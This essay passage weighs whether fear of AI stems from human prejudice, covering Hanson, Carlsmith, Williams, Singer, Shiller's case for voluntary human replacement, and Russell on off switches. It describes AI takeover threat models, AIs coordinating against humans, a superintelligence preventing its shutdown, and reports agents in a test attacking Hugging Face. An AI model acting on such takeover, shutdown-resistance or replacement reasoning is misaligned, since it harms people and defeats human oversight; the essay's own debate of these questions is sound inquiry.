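The argument depends most on its second step. A shepherd who fears wolves more than sheepdogs isn't prejudiced against wolves if wolves kill more sheep. Likewise, if AIs would be more dangerous than future humans, the extra danger is enough to explain the extra fear. Whether they would be more dangerous is a factual question about how AI systems will behave, including whether they would kill people, and disapproving of prejudice can't answer it. Part of the step also requires a value judgement, because people could agree about what an AI would do with the future and still disagree about whether the result was worthless.

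Even if the second step were true, Hanson would still have to show that the scientists' beliefs about AI come from group loyalty. A shepherd who grew up with false stories about wolves is mistaken about wolves, but that doesn't mean she favours her own kind. Group loyalty is also a poor explanation for the beliefs of people like Bengio, who changed his mind because of ChatGPT's performance.

One of Carlsmith's simpler replies is that fear of someone different is sometimes reasonable. If a man who likes to murder people is about to gain a lot of power, it is fine to protect your children and try to stop him. Carlsmith adds that people have long mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, so they should be very careful.

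He also denies that the people most worried about AI are indifferent to AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others like him are generally happy to care about an AI's welfare if it is conscious, even if its mind runs on silicon. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have written a paper on how humans and digital minds could share the world. Still, Carlsmith thinks people who write about AI risk pay too little attention to the tension between controlling AI and treating it well, and he fears that humanity will get the treatment of digital minds "horribly wrong".

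### Would AIs be more dangerous than future people?

Hanson thinks AIs would be no worse than people, mainly because companies will design them for jobs that people do now, so the AIs will have to think and act roughly like people. He also expects companies to test them heavily, because a firm whose AI misbehaves loses customers and may have to pay damages.

Hanson expects the incentives that restrain people to restrain AIs too, so he doesn't rely on AIs being kind. He notes that working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their property. As an economist, he thinks people refrain from such things less because they are good than because they fear punishment and disapproval. Those who rob one group also have to worry that they will be the next victims.

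Carlsmith finds two gaps in this. An AI can behave well enough to fit into a company without having humanlike values, just as a polite employee may care only about his salary. And laws protect people only while somebody can enforce them. If AI systems had most of the physical power, they might have little reason to fear human courts.

Workers have reasons to protect retirees even without the police, because they have parents and expect to be old themselves one day. An AI would lack the second reason, since it doesn't expect to become human.

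Hanson also argues that people already keep large organisations mostly under control, even though a big company is in effect superintelligent compared with one person. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that organisations are somewhat superintelligent but replies that AI systems would become much more so. Organisations are also made up of people, who can leak documents, resign or refuse an order. A company run entirely by AI would lose that protection unless its AI systems were willing to refuse orders too.

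Hanson also compares AIs with future humans. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and he thinks competition, chance and new technology caused most of the change. If this continues, people in the distant future will have values that their ancestors would find appalling, with or without AI, so he asks why anyone should worry only about AI's values. Ancient Greeks might have been horrified by the modern world, but modern people are glad that the Greeks didn't prevent it.

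Carlsmith thinks this is the more interesting half of the case, but he doubts that it supports Hanson's conclusion. Almost anyone is glad that nobody prevented their values from coming into existence. If people accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad too. He suggests that a better test is whether the Greeks would approve if they understood everything that had happened since. Perhaps Aristotle would come to see that slavery was wrong, in which case the Greeks would have had no reason to stop the change.

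But Hanson denies that good reasons had much to do with the change. He thinks the Greeks might understand the modern world perfectly and still be horrified by it. If a scientist who fears AI expects to be just as horrified by her own descendants' world, she could consistently respond by worrying about future humans too, rather than by worrying less about AI. She might then want more control over the future.

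Wanting more control over AI sounds sinister, and Hanson describes the worried scientists as wanting AI "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You push it towards another button that will create Bill, who has a strong sense of moral duty. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith admits that real AI training is less innocent, because developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists. If that system has a mind, this looks more like brainwashing. He remains uncomfortable with attempts to control the values of future beings, and thinks the worried side should be too.

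### One side or many?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's point, namely that people who "other" a group also tend to treat its members as all alike. People who tell stories about an AI takeover often assume that AI systems would join together against humanity, and some even refer to thousands of copies of a model by a single name.

The commenter compared AIs to clever people. All the clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side and have little to gain from becoming one. AIs might likewise form groups based on something other than being AIs, with some allied to humans. Conspiracy would also be risky, because every AI that heard about a plot could expose it. And an AI trained to catch other AIs lying would have no special reason to protect them as fellow AIs.

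The commenter has a good objection to the assumption that AIs would be loyal to each other. But AIs may cooperate more easily than clever people do, because copies of one model have the same training and possibly the same goals, while two clever strangers may have nothing in common. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together needed only similar tasks, not loyalty to other AIs. Hundreds of other agents in the same test did not join, which partly supports the objection.

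Another commenter replied that the outcome might look the same to humans even if AIs formed no coalition. In a rough historical parallel, Britain and France fought each other repeatedly in North America, and the native peoples still lost most of their land. The rivalry did help some of them for a time. The Iroquois, for example, kept much of their independence by balancing the British against the French until Britain won in 1763. People living among rival AIs might have similar leverage, and might also lose it once one side won.

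### Replacing humans in the argument

One way to test whether the danger argument depends on a belief in human superiority is to take humans out of it. Each of its four premises can describe any weaker party that faces a stronger one:

1. The stronger party could become so capable that the weaker one could not stop it.
2. Greater ability does not guarantee that the stronger party will care about the weaker one.
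3. Their aims may in fact differ.
4. The stronger party will find almost any aim easier to achieve if nobody can interfere and it controls plenty of resources, including some that the weaker party needs.

The argument includes no claim about who has greater worth or who deserves to rule. It works about as well, or as badly, for pairs very different from humans and AI.

| Weaker party | Stronger party | What might protect the weaker party |
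|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas | Humans | Conservationists and the laws they support |
| Retirees | Working adults | Affection, the law and the workers' own old age |
| An AI system that can suffer | Its developers | The developers' conscience |
| An older AI system | A more capable successor | Whatever aims the two have in common |
| Humans | A superintelligence | The aims that training gave it, and its need for human help |

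The fourth pair contains no humans. An AI system that cared about curing diseases would have reason to fear a smarter successor that cared only about winning at chess, because the successor might take the older system's computers. The older system would have this reason even if it didn't think its own kind of mind was better.

The stronger party could also be human. Some scientists worry that a few people might use obedient AI to seize power.

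The conclusion that the outcome is bad rests on a modest moral premise, that the weaker party's lives count for something, even if they count for no more than anyone else's. Someone who thought a human and a conscious AI mattered equally could still object to the AI killing eight billion humans. It is harder to say what she should think if their deaths made room for a much larger number of happy AIs, and the answer depends on whether she may favour humans at all.

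Replacing humans in the argument shows what the argument requires, but it can't show what a particular person thinks or feels. A worried scientist might have a sound argument and also dislike machines. The third pair in the table helps check for this bias. Someone who sees the danger when humans are the weaker party, but isn't worried when developers have complete power over an AI that can suffer, probably does care which side is human.

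### Fears that do depend on human rule

Some versions of the worry do seem to depend on humans staying dominant. Hanson describes a future in which AIs gradually become richer than people because they save more, work better or suffer fewer thefts. Nobody breaks the law, and humans live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. He writes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if AIs "earned their better positions fairly".

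He is right that the danger argument doesn't cover the case he describes, because nobody gets hurt. Someone might still object that human comfort would last only as long as the AIs allowed it, much as gorillas depend on human goodwill, but that would be the danger argument again. One could ask her whether she would still mind if human safety were somehow guaranteed. If she would, her objection is about who is in charge.

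Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests another test. In it he imagines "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers and that people can copy and speed up. He thinks ems would undercut many fears of AI, at least for people who regard them as far more human than other kinds of AI. Someone might prefer ems because they expect them to have kinder aims, which is a factual reason. But if they would still prefer ems to an AI with equal power and exactly the same aims, they are favouring humanness for its own sake.

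Some people in the debate do fear that humans will lose their dominance. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what people say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In seven chains, from six speakers, humans become obsolete and AI takes over the dominant role on Earth. Some of those speakers may expect marginalised humans to suffer, but the harm stated in the chains is the loss of humanity's position. Two other speakers feared that AI or another technology would wipe out all consciousness and with it everything of value. That fear does not depend on a premise about humans, because it would not apply to a world full of conscious machines.

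Other writers describe the matter as a conflict between two sides. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* compares members of a "pro-human movement" to military units that support one another, and calls Sutton a "collaborationist". This is close to what Hanson means by othering. But the paper also uses that word for AI specialists who get rich by replacing other people's jobs, and someone can object to lost livelihoods because workers matter, without thinking that humans must stay dominant.

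A voluntary handover is a harder case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology could persuade humanity to let AI set its goals, and counts this as a way of losing control. Its extreme example is Way of the Future, a short-lived attempt to found a religion that would worship AI. It acknowledges that some who favour succession by AI explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. If people gave up their power willingly and lived well afterwards, nobody could object on grounds of violence. A critic could still object that AI would choose bad goals, or that later generations could not reverse a decision they never made. A critic who made neither argument would have to say that humans ought to be the ones who decide.

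Like Christiano's "human sovereignty", this could mean humans governing their own lives or governing everyone, including any AI systems that turn out to be people. A people can demand self-government without claiming to be better than anyone else, as Ghanaians did when they sought independence from Britain. But "humans must rule for ever, however well anyone else would rule" sounds like a defence of empire if one replaces "humans" with "the British". Supporters of that demand would have to explain why the difference between humans and AIs justifies permanent rule when a difference between nations does not.

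How long the control is meant to last matters too. A country that quarantines travellers during an epidemic isn't treating them as inferior, and it lets them in once it knows they are healthy. People could similarly restrict AI systems while they can't reliably tell what goals those systems have. Deutsch and Sutton would still be right to ask how the systems fare in the meantime. But the restrictions would depend on a belief that humans should stay dominant only if people kept them after good evidence that lifting them was safe.

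## Is it a prejudice to prefer a human future?

Some people would want humans to stay in charge even if AI systems had proved trustworthy, or would regret a universe of happy machines only because it had no people in it. These people favour humans for being human. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, the philosopher Peter Singer repeats his long-held view that a bias towards one's own species resembles the biases behind racism and sexism in important respects. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the comparison was a mistake.

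### Williams and the wiser aliens

The Daily Princetonian covered the lecture in which Williams made his case in *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a few months before he died. *The Human Prejudice*, the essay based on the lecture, appeared after his death.

Williams first rejects the idea that the universe ranks its creatures. People once believed that humans mattered enormously in the scheme of things, and many now say that humans hardly matter at all. Williams thinks both views make the same mistake, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter or not matter. Humans are important to other humans, and someone who favours them need not claim more than that. According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said it was the critics who were trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

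A critic can reply that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice. Williams answers that few sexists thought "she's a woman" was enough by itself to justify denying someone the vote. When sexists and racists had to defend themselves, they claimed that women or black people were less intelligent or morally weaker, which was false and self-serving. Rescuers at a burning building don't need a theory of that kind, because hearing that there are human beings inside is reason enough to go in. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that the preference isn't a prejudice, since a critic could say it is so deep that nobody can even invent an excuse for it.

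He then asks what the critics would put in its place. Singer thinks killing a person is especially serious because of properties such as self-awareness and rationality. If these properties count because people value them, then being human should count too, since people also value that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again relies on a ranking that doesn't depend on what anyone values.

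Williams's argument does not establish this last step. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of philosophy course notes, points out that someone can judge from an ordinary human point of view, without a cosmic scale, that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. The argument therefore shows at most that his opponents' values have no firmer foundation than his own. Grau (2016), who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, describes the result in much the same way.

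Williams's best-known argument is a thought experiment about aliens. Humans have never had to deal with another species that could argue back, so he imagines one arriving. If the aliens want to kill everyone, people will defend themselves, and he finds that case easy. In a harder case, the aliens are kind, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have learned that they need to run these societies, because too much self-assertion by a species or a culture is destructive. They will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and as much of their culture as necessary.

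Some humans would collaborate with the aliens on principle, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would appeal to an ethical idea people already have, loyalty to their species, which is similar to the loyalty a Basque may feel to Basque culture. People seldom state this loyalty explicitly because no other species on Earth could make a rival appeal.

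Williams then supposes that the aliens study human history and conclude that human prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who has promised to set aside every attachment to humanity will find it hard to object, since her reluctance might be one more prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

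He accepts that loyalty to humanity is open to criticism, that group loyalties often come with lies and violence, and that opponents of speciesism are often right about how people treat animals. But he denies that human ethics needs a justification from outside human life. People can extend their sympathies to other creatures, and he points out that we call this "humane".

### Singer's reply

Singer answered Williams in 2009, in a passage that Grau quotes. He called the urge to side with humanity a tribal instinct, like "my tribe right or wrong", where the tribe could be a country, a race, a religion or a species. His answer to Williams's question was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would decide humanity had to be removed, but he would accept that decision if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

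The comparison with race is a serious problem for Williams. A white supremacist could also say that the universe has no opinion, that white people matter more to him, and that his loyalty needs no justification. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist whom Grau also discusses, adds that racists could drop their bogus theories about intelligence and just cite race, as Williams's rescuers cite humanity. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that a fact about people can be deep even if it could have been otherwise. This doesn't answer Singer, because racism would be no more respectable without the pseudoscience.

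A better answer is to limit what loyalty permits. Grau claims only that being human can matter morally, and leaves open when and how much. A mother may spend her savings on her daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's savings to do so. Slavery and segregation, like the theft, go beyond what loyalty permits. "My species right or wrong" would excuse similar crimes against aliens or machines. A limited loyalty would let people save a human first, or refuse to be governed by kindly aliens, but would not let them enslave anyone.

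It also matters which group is stronger. Williams notices that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but sympathise with it in subordinate ones, though he doesn't try to explain why. One plausible reason is that a weak group's loyalty mostly protects what it has, while a strong group's loyalty often protects what it took from others. Humans would be the weaker group if they faced a superintelligence, but the same loyalty would look much worse if they were dealing with an AI system that could suffer and couldn't resist, because they would then be the stronger group.

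Singer can still ask why species deserves any loyalty if race doesn't. A mother's loyalty to her daughter rests on their relationship, but most of the eight billion people alive will never meet. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the philosopher Shelly Kagan's claim that someone can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced. That helps the speciesist a little, since a person might reach the view by careful reflection, but the view could still be wrong.

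Perhaps the reason for loyalty to humanity is that people share a way of life, including childhood, language, illness and grief. In that case, the loyalty need not depend on biology. Savulescu imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon. He thinks they wouldn't much mind, and that this shows species doesn't matter. Grau concludes instead that people would go on regarding their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being was never about genes or chemistry. If he is right, loyalty to humanity might one day extend to some machines.

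Singer and Williams also disagree about impartiality. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, imagine an ideal observer who takes in everyone's experiences equally. Williams says feeling all the world's suffering at once would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that he has always counted happiness as well as suffering. Grau thinks the torment would be so great that the happiness would be little consolation. But a doctor can compare two treatments for a painful disease without feeling the patients' pain, so an impartial standard doesn't seem to require an observer who feels everyone's suffering.

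Judging creatures by their abilities instead of their species would not necessarily protect people from a superintelligence. Savulescu accepts that, on his view, cleverer people have more of a right to live. He also writes that there might be reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line".

### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for doing exactly that. He finds "something selfish" in the fear that cleverer machines will end humanity. Unlike Hanson, who calls AI systems descendants, or Sutton, who expects succession whether people like it or not, he argues that people should choose to be replaced. His argument has four premises:

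1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they want, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing and cruelty.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
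4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support artificial lives that go much better.

He concludes that, once such creatures are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them.

Shiller mostly takes the claims about technology for granted and defends the duty to future generations. Most people agree that it is wrong to gain a little now by harming later generations a lot, for example by heating the climate. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people who suffer from the heat would not have existed without the policy that caused it, so if their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

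Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, it must be wrong to choose a worse-off population when a better-off one is possible. People should then have an equally good reason to choose a better-off population over the one they would otherwise have had. He adds that almost any policy does some harm in the distant future, so people who counted only the harms could hardly do anything.

He rules out force against living people and does not want anyone to commit suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be smaller than the last. He would not forbid anyone to have children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the "good and decent thing" to do. He also admits that readers may take his conclusion as a sign that one of his assumptions is false.

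Shiller answers several objections quite easily. If some imperfections make life richer, he says, designers could include those, even gambling problems, and leave out the rest. His reply to anyone who values humanity for adding to the world's diversity is that artificial minds could vary far more than people do, and that a small number of humans could remain.

**Consent** is a harder problem, because voluntary extinction would need nearly everyone to agree for centuries, and Shiller rejects using force instead. A population that has one child per couple halves each generation, so eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear. If 1% of people refused, and they and their descendants had three children per couple, there would be more than eight billion of them after 12 generations.

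The harm to living people may not be small either. Many would be distressed to know that their families, languages and unfinished projects were going to end. Danaher suggests a partial remedy in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that creating such beings could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after they died. But people could have artificial descendants for this reason without giving up human ones.

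Replacement could also go wrong if the successors were not conscious, because the world might then be full of working machines with nobody to enjoy anything. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that people could never know whether they had created artificial minds. But he briefly argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, there is little reason to deny that the result would behave as people do, and considerable pressure to think it would have experiences too.

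Even someone who shares all Shiller's values has a good reason not to replace humanity while there is doubt about whether he is right. If there is a 90% chance that he is right and that the successors' lives would be twice as good as human ones, replacement has an expected value of 1.8, compared with 1 for carrying on. But people could also wait a century and study the question. Waiting would lose very little if the successors might flourish for millions of years, and it would avoid a mistake that nobody could undo.

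Shiller calls attachment to humanity understandable but says that such attachments lead to biases about sex, race and species. Some do, but a father who wouldn't exchange his daughter for a happier child refuses because he loves her, not because he is prejudiced against the other child. People can care about a language, a city or humanity in a similar way, without believing that it is better than everything that might replace it. An AI could feel the same about its own kind. Attachment doesn't justify unlimited harm to others, but it gives people a reason to keep what they love even when something better is available. The better creatures in Shiller's scenario don't exist yet, so it isn't obvious that keeping humanity would harm anyone.

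### Four futures

Whether replacing people with machines would harm anyone resembles an old question about farm animals. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, quotes the essayist Leslie Stephen, who wrote in 1896 that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Stephen meant that pigs would not exist if nobody ate them. If the pleasures of new pigs can make up for killing existing ones, perhaps the pleasures of new machines could make up for killing people.

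The simplest *impartial* view counts every being's well-being equally, whatever the being is made of and whether or not it exists yet, and favours the future with the greatest total well-being. On a *person-affecting* view, a future is worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so a happy being who is never created loses nothing. A *human-favouring* view gives extra importance to humans, their survival or their rule because they are human.

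Suppose eight billion people have an average of 40 good years left, or 320 billion in total. Suppose also that if humanity survives, present and future people will enjoy 100 trillion good years altogether, and that if AI systems replace humanity and flourish, they will enjoy 1,000 trillion equally good years.

| Future | Impartial view | Person-affecting view | Human-favouring view |
|---|---|---|---|
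| Everyone is killed and nothing of value follows | Condemns it | Condemns it | Condemns it |
| Everyone is killed and flourishing minds follow | May approve, if it only adds up well-being | Condemns it | Usually condemns it |
| Humans live on but no longer rule | Depends on how well everyone lives | Depends on what people lose | Condemns it if human rule matters for its own sake |
| Humans and AIs share power | Accepts it if everyone does well | Accepts it if nobody loses by it | Accepts it unless humans must be supreme |

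The first future is bad on all three views. On the impartial view, 100 trillion good years would be lost; on the person-affecting view, living people would lose 320 billion; and on the human-favouring view, the species that matters most would die out. An impartial thinker could disagree if she believed that life contains more misery than happiness, but she would then also have to welcome an asteroid that wiped out all life. The main argument for fearing AI includes futures of this kind, such as one in which an unconscious machine covers the planet with computers to prove a theorem, and people can object to them without favouring humans.

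If flourishing minds replace humanity, simply adding up the years of life favours killing everyone, by 1,000 trillion to 100 trillion. The person-affecting view gives the opposite answer, because eight billion people would lose their lives, while the new minds would lose nothing by never being created. A mild preference for humans may not be enough to condemn this future. Someone who counted each human year double would get 200 trillion years for humanity, still far less than 1,000 trillion. To condemn it, she would have to give human years more than ten times the weight, or refuse to make the trade at all, as Williams's resisters would.

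Someone who believes that individuals have rights can also refuse without favouring humans. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. A person who applies the same rule to all thinking beings would condemn killing either humans or AIs to make room for the other. As long as nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, people also can't be sure that a takeover would lead to this future rather than the first one.

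The future in which humans live on without ruling is close to life under Williams's managerial aliens. On an impartial view, who rules matters only because it affects how well everyone lives. AIs might govern better than people do, but if governing oneself is part of a good life, both human and artificial minds would lose something by being ruled by others. A person-affecting view gives grounds to object on behalf of people who already govern themselves and want to continue. Those grounds are weaker for people born under AI rule, because different people would probably have been born without it (the non-identity problem again). If everyone born under AI rule lives well, wants nothing changed and could change things if they wished, the remaining objection is that humans ought to be in charge, which does require favouring humans.

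Sharing power is the easiest of the four futures to accept in principle, although the details could be difficult. Williams warns that two species could agree on universal moral principles and still not know how to live together. He thinks the best they could manage might be a non-aggression pact and a good distance between them. Voting would also be a problem. If each copy of an AI had a vote, a company could make a billion copies overnight and outvote a country. Objecting to this need not be prejudice against AI, since the same objection would apply to a human politician who could copy himself before an election.

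## Does belief in human superiority produce fear or complacency?

Anthropocentric complacency is the unexamined assumption that human intelligence is, or ought to remain, the highest. Someone who thinks humans ought to remain the most intelligent will fear a superintelligence if she expects one, but she has no reason to fear one if she is sure that humans will always be the most intelligent. Wanting humans to stay in charge also gives her a motive for deciding that nobody could ever build a superintelligence.

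People can also move from complacency to fear. Douglas Hofstadter was confident that no mere program could write moving music, and he became frightened when one seemed to do it.

### Turing and the commanding position

Turing (1950) described how a wish for superiority can turn into a belief in it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he listed objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." This reasoning is mistaken because dreadful consequences aren't evidence that machines can't think.

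Turing said that people seldom put the objection so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who considered the subject. They like to believe that "Man" is superior to the rest of creation, and ideally *necessarily* superior, because then "there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking more than other people do. He didn't bother to refute the objection and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

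Turing had described both reactions two years earlier, in a report on intelligent machinery. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) quotes his remark that people are unwilling to admit that "mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power". Turing added that those who did admit the possibility all agreed that having such rivals would be "very disagreeable". He doubted that argument would change anyone's mind but thought that building the machines might.

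In a 1947 lecture, Turing predicted what denial would look like. He expected computers to take over work from the experts who programmed them, whom he called the "masters". The masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

Turing discussed this fear in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. He said a thinking machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could control such machines by cutting the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He said pigs or rats could in theory humble people in the same way, but nobody worries about this because these animals have lived alongside humans for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years,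 which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, thinks he was making fun of people who feared a machine takeover. Gonçalves reads the talks as serious satire of intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On that reading, Turing rather looked forward to seeing some people humbled. Either way, he is an awkward example of a scientist who feared for humanity's survival, because the harm he described in the May talk was mainly to human pride.

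Turing had another explanation, besides pride, for why people dismiss thinking machines. He thought most of those who said a machine would never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream were generalising from experience. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People can make this mistake without wanting to be superior, and better evidence can correct it.

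### Russell's catalogue of denial

Almost seventy years later, Stuart Russell complained that experts who should have been thinking hard about superintelligence had instead put their effort into "various forms of denial". *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which he published in 2019, collects arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences. The last column of the table covers whether each argument requires a belief in human superiority.

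| Argument | Russell's reply | Does it need human superiority? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over | It hardly merits refutation | No |
| People can always switch a machine off | A superintelligence would have thought of that and prevented it | Yes, if it assumes that people would outwit a cleverer machine |
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Chimpanzees may have better short-term memory than people, but they survive only because people let them | No |
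| Superhuman AI is probably impossible | Nobody has given any evidence for this | Possibly |
| It is too far off to worry about, like overpopulation on Mars | The time to start depends on how long the preparations take | No |
| People who talk about risks ignore the benefits | Without safety there will be no benefits | No |

Most of the arguments on the list have little to do with pride in being human. The last, which Russell attributes to Mark Zuckerberg and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, reflects confidence in AI. Russell replies by citing the history of nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident.

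Russell suspected that the denial came from tribalism rather than human pride, with researchers defending their field against what they saw as an attack. He found it odd that they would do so by claiming that the field could never reach its goal. A report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, stated that a "race of superhuman robots" was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

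This is only a guess about motives. It may also overstate the report's claim, since someone could doubt that a race of robots will ever exist and still expect very capable software. Because Russell chose the arguments himself, the list can't show how common each one is.

Overconfidence in human cleverness is most likely to appear in beliefs about the off switch, and Russell may have misread Turing on this subject. He quotes the 1951 talk as evidence that Turing had little faith in switching machines off. The words "even if we could" suggest some doubt, but Turing's point was that people would feel humbled even if the switch worked. A reliable off switch would remove most of the danger that worries Russell but would not relieve wounded pride, so asking someone whether such a switch would satisfy her is one way to find out which of the two bothers her.

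### What experiments have measured

Psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, on how people react when machines become more like them. They first divided human traits into those people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those people consider distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for shared traits and large for distinctive ones.

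In the main test, the researchers split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive traits such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect.

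If people define humanity by whatever machines can't yet do, no machine can threaten its special status for long, because they can always change the definition, and that would be a kind of complacency. But the participants rated traits rather than dangers, so their answers fit fear equally well. Someone who decides that morality makes people human might relax because machines lack it, or might become more alarmed at the idea of giving power to something without it.

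People may also run out of traits to claim as distinctively human. Writing about the study for other psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that AI increasingly shares such traits. They leave open whether people will get used to this or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines.

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) examines whether people feel more threatened by robots that seem to act autonomously. It distinguishes realistic threats, to things such as safety and resources, from threats to human identity and uniqueness, and concludes that autonomous robots pose both. A person who feels both could easily mistake one for the other, so she might say she is worried about safety when much of her discomfort is about status, or the reverse.

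A related idea is that robots unsettle people by resembling them too closely. IEEE Spectrum describes this idea, called the threat to distinctiveness hypothesis, as a possible reason why people resist social robots, which are designed to look human. It doesn't explain the fear of superintelligence well, because a program running in a data centre doesn't look like anyone, and the argument that it could be dangerous depends on what it can do.

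No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people who believe in human supremacy are more likely to fear superintelligence or to dismiss it. To find out, researchers would have to ask people separately how likely they think a superintelligence is and how bad they think it would be. Believers in human supremacy should rate superintelligence as less likely than other people do if their belief leads to denial, and as worse if it leads to dread.

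A survey with a single question about worry could miss both effects. Suppose 100 people believe strongly in human supremacy. Fifty of them think no machine could ever compete and rate their worry at 1 out of 10, while the other fifty expect a rival and rate it at 9. Their average is 5, the same as in a group where everyone answers 5, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the belief makes no difference.

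### Newport's doubts about the leading companies

Without such a study, people can only judge each dismissal by the reasons given for it. Someone can doubt that superintelligence is coming without believing that humans are superior.

The computer scientist Cal Newport gave reasons of this sort in September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. He argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic can't create superintelligence. He says nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible. He also says that making large language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that if superintelligence is possible, many important innovations are still missing. He calls the companies' hope that their models will work out the rest a "rhetorical crutch"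 that futurists have used since the 1960s.

None of this depends on human superiority, and Newport isn't complacent. He thinks the belief in superintelligence makes companies reckless, because people who think they are racing for humanity's future care less about the damage they do. He compares the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will win a navigation contest. He expects more trouble of that kind rather than human extinction, and wants somebody to intervene.

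One of Newport's readers objected that AI was improving too fast for him to be right. The reader cited ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning that doesn't depend on language. Without giving a source, the reader said the leading models couldn't score above 2% on it early in 2026 but had "completely solved" it by September. The reader expected many of the missing innovations to arrive over the next few years.

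Gains that large within a year would be strong evidence against the view that AI models have stopped improving. They would be weaker evidence against Newport's view, because even a perfect score on one reasoning test is a long way from superintelligence. Nobody can tell from such scores how much of the improvement came from bigger models and how much from new ideas, which is what he and the companies disagree about. Many researchers share his doubt, including most of those in the October Cybernews poll, who thought that superintelligence would need a further breakthrough.

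Newport's dismissal of self-improving AI has held up less well. The idea is sixty years old, but that doesn't make it wrong, and METR's November report attributed most of the faster development at Anthropic to AI models. Faster development under human direction is still far from a machine that improves itself without people, but it gives the companies' hope some basis beyond rhetoric. Newport also doesn't name the missing innovations in his essay, so it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

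Another reader argued that superintelligence is impossible in principle. The reader started from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. People can sometimes see that such a statement is true, so the reader concluded that every machine will sometimes need human help.

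Turing answered a version of this in 1950. He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He accepted that catching a machine out gives people a genuine feeling of superiority, but called it a "petty triumph" over one machine, when another might be cleverer. The reader's argument also only rules out a machine that never makes a mistake and beats people at every problem. A system could fail to answer some questions in logic and still be much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

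### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

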